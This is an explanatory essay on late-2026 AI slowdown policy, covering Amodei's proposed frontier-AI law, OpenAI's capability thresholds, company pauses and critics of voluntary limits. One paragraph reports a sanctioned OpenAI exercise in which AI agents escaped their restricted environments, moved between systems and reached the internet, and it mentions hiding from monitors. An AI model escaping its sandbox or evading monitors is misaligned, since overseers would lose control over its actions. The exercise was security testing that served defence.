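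Trump refused to slow AI down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal matters even for voluntary steps, because companies may need his government's legal permission to coordinate.

The Chinese response was also hostile. Alberto reports that the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China reason to think so, since he wanted both cooperation on safety and tight restrictions on chip exports. China's rejection of that package doesn't show that it would reject a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

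On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and on the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. It is evidence that a president who opposes limits may still accept audits. The companies also had a reason to sign, since a voluntary accord could weaken the case for a law.

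### October and November 2026

Both leading companies asked for limits again on 30 November. By then Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time, and the Democrats had won the midterm elections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail.

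- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
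- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The first and third elements cover reporting and access. The other three include binding limits, although Amodei did not say which capability levels should trigger the last one. The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

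Anthropic adopted some of this on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model to make future ones more capable. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the next pretraining run from November to January. It may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its safety progress. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so pausing further releases was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been a few weeks earlier.

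Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will slow down as a precaution. It is also somewhat at odds with the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy, because the company has now delayed training while its rivals carry on. Anthropic may be able to accept a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. It calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so it can drop them as it dropped the earlier promise.

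OpenAI's proposal appeared a few hours after Amodei's. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

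OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make its systems much more capable without crossing a threshold.

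The main difference between the two proposals is that OpenAI's relies on an agreement between companies, while Anthropic's relies on law. OpenAI's proposal names nobody to verify the agreement or punish violations. A law looks unlikely while Trump is president, since he could veto it even after the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

### How companies used the time, and whether rivals caught up

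OpenAI used much of the time it gained to work on security. During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, and that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training.

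This work limits the damage a misaligned model can do without changing what the model tries to do. Alignment research had a clearer role in the August delay to OpenAI's largest run. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The run went ahead ten days after OpenAI announced the delay. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

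Anthropic says it moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability research. It also says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These transfers are the best available sign that a delay can redirect effort as Amodei hopes, but the figures don't show how many people went to alignment in particular or how much compute went with them. The compute matters because, in Gan's models, a pause is much more useful if the company also moves its compute into safety research.

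There is little evidence yet on whether rivals used the time to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic report on Amodei's plan, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google must have started developing these models long before OpenAI's 11-day pause, so the pause can't have helped it much. Anthropic's delay is too recent to have had a visible effect.

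Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks if its rival kept going at full speed. He puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the same delay would erase between an eighth and a quarter of it. Both figures may overstate the loss if rivals slow down when the leader does, as in Gan's model.

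OpenAI also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. It said its September pause had real drawbacks, but it could not tell whether anyone else was holding back. Embedded evaluators could provide that information if companies allowed them to share it.

### The case against voluntary steps

Supporters of a halt think people who favor pacing misunderstand the danger. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and likened Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and that the driver needs to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders uses a similar image for the bill he introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently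 ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Häggström makes a good case against the 14-day wait. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would add 12 to 18 months, about the year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. But these are upper limits, because a company could keep using its older models for research during each wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also considers the legal version too fast, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He thinks nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

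Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, raise the more basic objection that regulators can't judge models one at a time because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later. Under such a system, companies could continue dangerously with official approval. If Westover and Sheffield are right, their own organisation's proposed risk cap has the same problem. A cap on compute would avoid it, but Amodei prefers capability thresholds.

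Companies can also do less than they voluntarily promised. Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but writes that neither is giving them the full employee-like access it promised. Companies have secrets to protect, and openness is expensive and annoying even for people who mean well.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither possible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He defends voluntary steps as a way to act while legislators work on laws, but agrees that self-regulation is not enough. He also expects rivals to copy good practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become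 more interested in it.

OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators supports him on this point. But a company can admit evaluators without falling behind its competitors, while delaying a model may lose it customers. The spread of safety practices that barely affect a company's competitive position is therefore weak evidence that companies will also adopt ones that put them at a disadvantage.

Zvi thinks the United States could slow down more than Amodei suggests, because it has a large lead over China and other ways to restrain Chinese development. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would, their disagreement is mainly about feasibility, and a way to verify compliance could resolve much of it. Better verification would not change Amodei's mind if he opposes even that pause.

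Some people in the industry oppose even Amodei's version. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that the plan aligns AI but not the officials who would hold power over it, and that large companies could use the rules to shut out smaller ones. Scott Alexander had considered this possibility in 2022, writing on Astral Codex Ten that a law allowing only three big companies to research human-level AI, slowly and carefully, would please both the companies and the alignment community. He disliked the idea as a "sort-of-libertarian" but would accept it if nothing else worked. Amodei's proposal would apply only to frontier companies, which protects small firms from its costs but doesn't prevent the largest ones from influencing the rules.

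Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a more direct reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law and that he will make his five proposals a top priority. Bullock predicts the company will keep opposing strong laws in practice. As a test, he suggests that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.
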